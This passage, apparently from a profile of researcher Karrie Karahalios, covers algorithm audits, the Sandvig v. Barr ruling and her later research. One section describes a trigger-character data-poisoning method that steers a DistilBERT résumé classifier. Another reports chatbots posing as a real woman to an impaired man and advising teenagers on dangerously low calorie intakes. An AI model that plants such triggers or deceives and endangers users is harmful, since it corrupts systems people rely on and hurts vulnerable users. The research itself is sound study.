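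The researchers first had to give each sock puppet an identity. Unlike a landlord meeting a tester, a website usually can't see a person's race, but it may rely on their browsing history instead. Tracking technologies record which sites a person visits, and data brokers use these records to infer race, gender and income. Asplund and colleagues therefore trained each profile to look like a member of a particular group, or of a combination of groups such as Black women, before testing what websites showed it.

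They also set out how to verify the profiles. If advertisers had not detected any difference between two profiles, they would have no reason to treat them differently, and the audit would find no discrimination even in a discriminatory market.

With the profiles ready, the researchers ran two tests:

- **Advertisements.** The sock puppets visited several sites and collected the ads they received. The researchers then compared the number and content of the housing ads across profiles.
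- **Property rankings.** The sock puppets searched for homes on major housing and real estate sites, and the researchers compared the order in which each site recommended properties.

The dataset Karahalios (2020) released with the paper covers 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019. For each ad, it gives the time, the page, the training the profile had received and, where the program captured them, the image and title. The researchers removed duplicate images automatically and coded the rest by interest and targeting. For each visit to a housing site, the dataset gives the place searched and the location, price and number of rooms of the top listings. Other researchers can check the comparisons or look for patterns the original team didn't test.

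Asplund and colleagues found that the number and type of housing ads varied with a profile's race, and that property recommendations were biased by gender. In their abstract, they don't give the size of either effect or say which group fared worse.

They tested for *indirect* discrimination, a correlation between what users see and their protected traits, even if the system neither knows nor uses those traits. A site that had never stored anyone's race could still fail this test by responding to browsing habits that vary with race. Asplund (2019), in his master's thesis of the same name, likewise wrote of the "perceived" race or gender of a profile.

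That is a sensible thing to measure, because a home seeker who misses a listing is no better off if the cause was their browsing history. But the sock puppets followed patterns that researchers associated with a group, and real members of that group browse in many different ways. The audit is therefore better evidence of how systems respond to those patterns than of what an average Black or female home seeker sees. Researchers also can't easily tell from the audit who was responsible for the ads. An advertiser may have chosen its audience, the advertising network may have predicted who would click, or a company selling something else may have bid more for the same space.

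In another experiment, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Mislove and other researchers bought ads on Facebook and measured who received them. They ran their job ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so competition from other advertisers couldn't explain why some reached different groups. They also ran housing ads that varied the type of property and its implied cost. Delivery of the housing ads was significantly skewed by race but only slightly by gender. So a platform can produce a racial difference in who sees housing ads even when the advertiser hasn't asked for one. The researchers could not tell which features of the ads caused the difference, or whether real housing ads were delivered the same way.

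Later researchers have changed both parts of the method. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model controls each sock puppet. Its instructions specify an age, gender, race, education, city and one of nine political types, and the model generates behavior to match. Researchers don't have to script every profile, but the results depend on how the model represents each group.

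Others now audit the advice that language models give to home seekers. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts about renting and buying to GPT-4 and found that it steered people by race. Samad and colleagues then tested seven models in four cities and found that steering varied considerably between cities. These experiments recorded which neighbourhoods a model suggested, but they had no list of available homes, so they couldn't show whether the model had passed over a better home. The 2020 audit recorded real listings with their prices and sizes, but its ranking test compared the order of the listings, not how well they suited the user.

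### The 2020 ruling

Mislove and Wilson's remaining claim took another two years. The government quoted their testimony to argue that they had no concrete plans. Bates found they had meant only that they did not yet have software, a schedule or assigned students. Wilson already had funding and ethics approval, and the two had named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites where they might use false accounts.

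In March 2020, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. Under his ruling, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by getting around an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who is entitled to the information. Mislove and Wilson would not be bypassing such a gate, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves and would pay where a site charged.

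This reversed his 2018 view of false accounts. Bates said he had reflected further and seen more evidence about the sites' terms. Such terms are long, dense and subject to change, and some sites only link to them at the bottom of a page, so they don't give people fair warning of a crime. He also worried that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction and each webmaster into his own legislature". Courts also resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour and prefer readings that avoid constitutional problems.

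Bates concluded, as the researchers had hoped, that their planned work was not a crime under the CFAA. He therefore dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment gave them a right to audit websites. If Congress rewrote the CFAA to cover false accounts, the researchers would have to argue the free speech question from the beginning.

He also left open whether a company could withdraw authorization by sending a researcher a cease-and-desist letter, and whether a researcher could use false or borrowed business details to pass a check. Wilson had used such details on CareerBuilder in 2016 but said he would not do so in the planned research.

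### Did the case change the definition of hacking?

The court record supports a more limited claim than the one the MIT Media Lab made when it announced Karahalios's appointment, that the lawsuit is widely considered to have "changed the definition of 'hacking' in the U.S." A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Bates didn't present his conclusion as new. He wrote that most courts to consider the question had already found no criminal liability for breaking a consumer site's terms, and cited *Drew* among them. Karahalios was no longer pursuing a claim when he reached that conclusion. Her part of the case had produced the 2018 opinion on bots and scraping.

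In June 2021, the Supreme Court decided a different case, *Van Buren v. United States*, and its ruling binds every federal court. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department prohibited using it for that purpose. The majority asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down.

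That is close to Bates's reasoning in 2018, when he separated access to information from its use. But the Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies count too. Bates had answered that question for consumer websites in 2020, and other courts could still treat his answer as persuasive but did not have to follow it.

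The lawsuit's influence is easier to see in the Justice Department's charging policy of May 2022. In announcing the policy, the department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges. The plaintiffs had wanted to study these kinds of sites, so the case very probably shaped the wording. The policy is firmer than the 2014 version, which said only that prosecution might not be warranted. But a later administration can withdraw it, and under the policy, someone who ignores a clear cease-and-desist letter is no longer considered authorized to access the site.

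A company can still sue. The CFAA allows civil claims as well as prosecutions, and the court in *Sandvig v. Barr* noted that breaking terms of service may have consequences under other federal and state laws. LinkedIn, for example, had a legal dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that scraped its members' public profiles. A federal appeals court thought that scraping public pages probably did not violate the CFAA, but in November 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn, both by scraping and through contractors who used false accounts. An academic auditor who used the same techniques would have a more sympathetic purpose but could face the same kind of claim.

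## What is her present role, and how has her work been recognised?

On 1 September 2025 Karahalios returned to MIT as a full professor at the Media Lab, where her research group is called Social Algorithms. She wrote in the lab's announcement of her appointment that "audits are a first step but there is more to do." She said her newer work aims for broader respect for persons and human dignity.

The group studies how algorithms in daily life affect people's access, agency and opportunity, often without their noticing. The MIT Media Lab says the group wants to move "beyond the illusions of control and safety" towards systems that people can contest and whose safety rests on evidence. Karahalios has said people often blame themselves when a system behaves unexpectedly, as participants did in the 2018 experiment with fake feed settings.

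In August 2026, her Illinois faculty page still listed her as a professor of computer science and co-director of the center she founded there. It also listed affiliations with electrical and computer engineering, the Coordinated Science Laboratory, the library and information science school and the Unit for Criticism and Interpretive Theory. Her Media Lab profile puts all these posts in the past, so the Illinois page is almost certainly out of date about her professorship. Her role at the center is less clear, because the 2025 announcement called her its co-director while the profile says she "co-directed" it. Neither MIT page mentions a continuing Illinois appointment.

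### Contestable systems

A contestable system lets the people it affects question and change its decisions. Karahalios plans to design such systems for city government, where residents would hold a dialogue with both an AI system and a governing body such as a city council.

Suppose a city used an AI system to decide which streets to repair first. A resident whose street ranked near the bottom could ask the system why, and might find that it had relied on an old survey. New information could correct that factual error. But the survey might be accurate, and the street might rank low because the city gave priority to roads with heavy traffic. The resident would then be objecting to a policy, which only the council could change, however well a chatbot explained the ranking.

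The announced plan doesn't specify whether a council would have to reply, or what would happen to a decision while someone contested it. These details matter because a system could let people object without their objections having any effect, like a slider that does nothing.

Contestable city government is still a plan, but Karahalios has published on contestability since 2019, mostly about social media. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2019 conference contribution with Kristen Vaccaro, Deirdre Mulligan and others, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*. A 2020 paper with Vaccaro and Sandvig examined how users experience contesting a platform's automated moderation. Its title quotes the remark "At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants". She published another paper on contesting moderation in 2021. The problem would be different for cities, because residents can vote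 out a council, a power Facebook's users don't have over the company.

### Matching rules to the people they govern

She also plans to improve online governance by bringing the rules of governing bodies, such as platform moderators, closer to the public's views. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), which she wrote with first author Vinay Koshy and three colleagues, studied agreement between users and moderators on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In 2025 Koshy, Karahalios and others published Venire, a system that uses machine learning to guide panel reviews of content in online communities.

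Measuring a gap between users and moderators doesn't show which side should change. Moderators may be enforcing a rule that nobody wants, or protecting a minority from something most users would allow. A simple poll can't easily separate these cases, because it gives mild and strong preferences the same weight.

Karahalios has worked on one alternative, the quadratic survey, in which each person spends a fixed budget of credits on the options they care about. Casting *n* votes for an option takes *n*² credits, so one vote takes 1, two take 4 and three take 9. People can express a strong preference, but doing so leaves them far fewer credits for other options. The drawback is that dividing a budget among many options takes mental effort. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which Karahalios was the sixth of seven authors, examined that effort and how the survey's interface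 design affects it.

### When two groups try to steer one algorithm

Many systems learn from their users, so a group of users can try to change a system by changing the data they supply, without waiting for a company or council to act. For instance, fans of a little-known musician might all rate the same songs highly so that a recommender offers those songs to more people. Researchers call such a group a collective. Earlier studies had considered only one collective at a time, although several could easily be working on the same platform without knowing about each other.

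*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested what happens when two groups with separate aims act at the same time. Aditya Karan of Illinois was the first of its four authors, and Karahalios was the third.

Their first experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort résumés by job type. Members of each collective inserted a particular character every 20 words in their own résumés and changed the job label to one the collective had chosen. The researchers then trained the model on data that included these altered résumés. A collective succeeded if the model assigned its chosen label to other résumés containing the same character.

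A collective acting alone could succeed almost 100% of the time, but its success rate fell in some cases to nearly 25% when a second collective was also acting. This happened even when the two groups used different characters and wanted different labels, and so had no apparent reason to interfere with each other.

The likely cause was the tokenizer, which breaks text into units before the model processes it. Neither character appeared in the original résumés, and the tokenizer treated the two as identical, so the model received what looked like one signal with two contradictory labels. One collective needed nearly twice as many members as the other to get the result it wanted.

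When the researchers chose two characters that occurred in the data, but fewer than 30 times in 25,000 entries, the second collective sometimes helped the first, especially when few people took part. Two collectives that wanted the same label but used different characters lost almost nothing. An organiser who can't inspect the model would have trouble predicting these effects.

A later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), gives a way to understand the result. It treats the training data as a mixture,

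*P* = (1 − ᾱ)*P*₀ + Σ αⱼ*P*ⱼ

where *P*₀ is the original data, αⱼ is the share of people in collective *j*, *P*ⱼ is the data they supply, and ᾱ is the combined share of all the collectives. For any given input, three things affect whether the model chooses a collective's label: how far the original data already favour that label, how much altered data from groups with the same target resembles the input, and how much from groups with a rival target does. A rival therefore does damage where its altered data look like yours. In the résumé experiment, the tokenizer made two different signals look the same.

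Karan and colleagues also simulated campaigns on a film recommender, using the MovieLens dataset. They sorted users into ten clusters by taste and formed collectives of 10, 20 or 50 people, some drawn from a single cluster and some mixed. Each collective picked ten films that its members liked and set their ratings to either the maximum of 5 or the minimum of 1. The researchers measured the hit ratio *H*, the fraction of users who had the target films among their top ten recommendations. They then calculated how collective *j* affected collective *i*:

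*CT*(*i*, *j*) = *H*(both) / *H*(neither) − *H*(*i* alone) / *H*(neither)

If a group promoting a film raised its hit ratio to 1.5 times the original when acting alone, but only to 1.3 times with the other group present, the score would be −0.2.

Two groups helped each other when both were promoting films or both were demoting them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had built the two groups from the clusters furthest apart in taste. A group's size mattered much more than how similar its members were, though demoting groups tended to do worse when all their members came from one cluster. Demoting was also easier than promoting, perhaps because a film needs only a small push to drop out of a top ten.

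In these simulations, every member did exactly as planned, but real campaigns would have stragglers and disagreements. The résumé test also assumed that people could change the label on their own training data, which few job applicants can do. The 75-point drop is best read as proof that unintended conflict can be severe, since other characters produced none.

The methods closely resemble those of people who post fake reviews for money. Karan and colleagues objected to treating everyone who manipulates a model as an attacker, because that assumes the model deserves protection. They accepted that others could use their findings for worse purposes and called for more transparent platforms. But it may be impossible for a platform to tell whether a sudden run of five-star ratings comes from fans or paid reviewers.

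### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Karahalios was the last author of a study of generative AI among university students with disabilities. Atcheson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *I'd Never Actually Realized How Big An Impact It Had Until Now*, surveyed 62 students and interviewed 21 at two universities. Students said the tools were useful for adapting course material, looking after themselves and self-advocacy. They also worried about the risks, found university policies unclear and wanted guidance on which uses were safe and acceptable. The study records students' opinions of the tools but doesn't measure whether they learned more or got better support, and a sample of this size can't represent the wide range of disabilities at universities.

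Her work with new Media Lab colleagues deals with more serious harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used reported cases to model how conversations with AI might contribute to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Karahalios was the fourth of five authors. In one case, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. He was badly injured in a fall while travelling to meet her and later died. In another, chatbots on Character.AI posed as weight-loss coaches and suggested dangerously low calorie intakes to teenagers.

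Such cases help researchers decide what to test for, but they don't show how often these harms occur. Researchers also can't easily tell from a single case how much the chatbot contributed, particularly if the person was already ill. A simulation can reveal a dangerous reply, but not what a real person would have done after reading it.

*Control in Context* (2026) again takes up control, examining how smart home users deal with proxy-based schemes. The Media Lab lists Ali Zaidi as first author and Karahalios as last of seven. The study follows a 2023 paper, also led by Zaidi, on what a smart home should do when two automatic routines conflict. A 2021 paper looked at "passenger" users, who live with devices that someone else has set up. A household is a small version of the problem she wants to study in cities, since one person's settings affect everyone in the building.

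### Honours

The main honours in the table come from her Illinois and Media Lab pages, which agree on the year wherever both give one.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | CAREER Award | US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Early-career research and teaching |
| 2008 | A. Richard Newton Breakthrough Research Award | Microsoft Research | Breakthrough research |
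| 2009–10 | Berkman Faculty Fellowship | Berkman Center, Harvard | Research on the internet and society |
| 2010 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Early-career research |
| 2019 | Distinguished Member | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Contributions to computing |
| 2019 | University Scholar | University of Illinois | Distinction as a faculty member |
| 2008 | Best Paper | CHI | *The Network in the Garden* |
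| 2009 | Best Paper | CHI | *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* |
| 2015 | Best Paper | CHI | *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* |
| 2017, 2025 | Best Paper | CHI | Papers not named |
| 2020 | Best Paper | SIGMOD | A paper on data management |
| 2023 | Best Paper | CSCW | Paper not named |

CHI is the ACM's main conference on human-computer interaction, SIGMOD its conference on data management, and CSCW its conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Karahalios also received honourable mentions at CHI in 2018, 2021 and 2024 and at CSCW in 2019, and she won Illinois's Public Engagement Award in 2015.

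She co-wrote three papers at CHI 2025: the study of students with disabilities, *Organize, Then Vote* and the repeat of the fake settings experiment. Her Media Lab profile lists a Best Paper Award for that year but doesn't name the winning paper. Vogel and Ciolfi (2025) reported in *Best Paper and Honorable Mention Awards at CHI 2025* that 50 of the 5,014 submissions received the top award. The awards committee used reviewers' nominations and their scores for originality, quality and significance.

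That makes the prize a good sign of how specialists judged a paper when it was new, but not of whether its results will hold up. For example, the 2009 paper on tie strength won, but a later study with fewer variables was much less accurate.

### Service to the field

Karahalios has chaired the steering committee of the CSCW conference but no longer does. MIT's 2025 announcement describes her as chair, while her MIT profile describes her only as a current member. CSCW's *Steering Committee* page once listed her as chair elect, under Andrea Forte of Drexel University, and by December 2024 the page for the 2025 conference listed her as chair. In November 2025, a CSCW notice about that year's town hall called Susan Fussell the new chair.

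She had helped run the conference before that, co-editing its companion proceedings in 2018 and 2019, the second time with her former student Eric Gilbert. She also belongs to the Advisory Council of SIGCHI, the ACM group for human-computer interaction. According to SIGCHI's *All Committees*, the council helps the group's president with broad problems as they arise.
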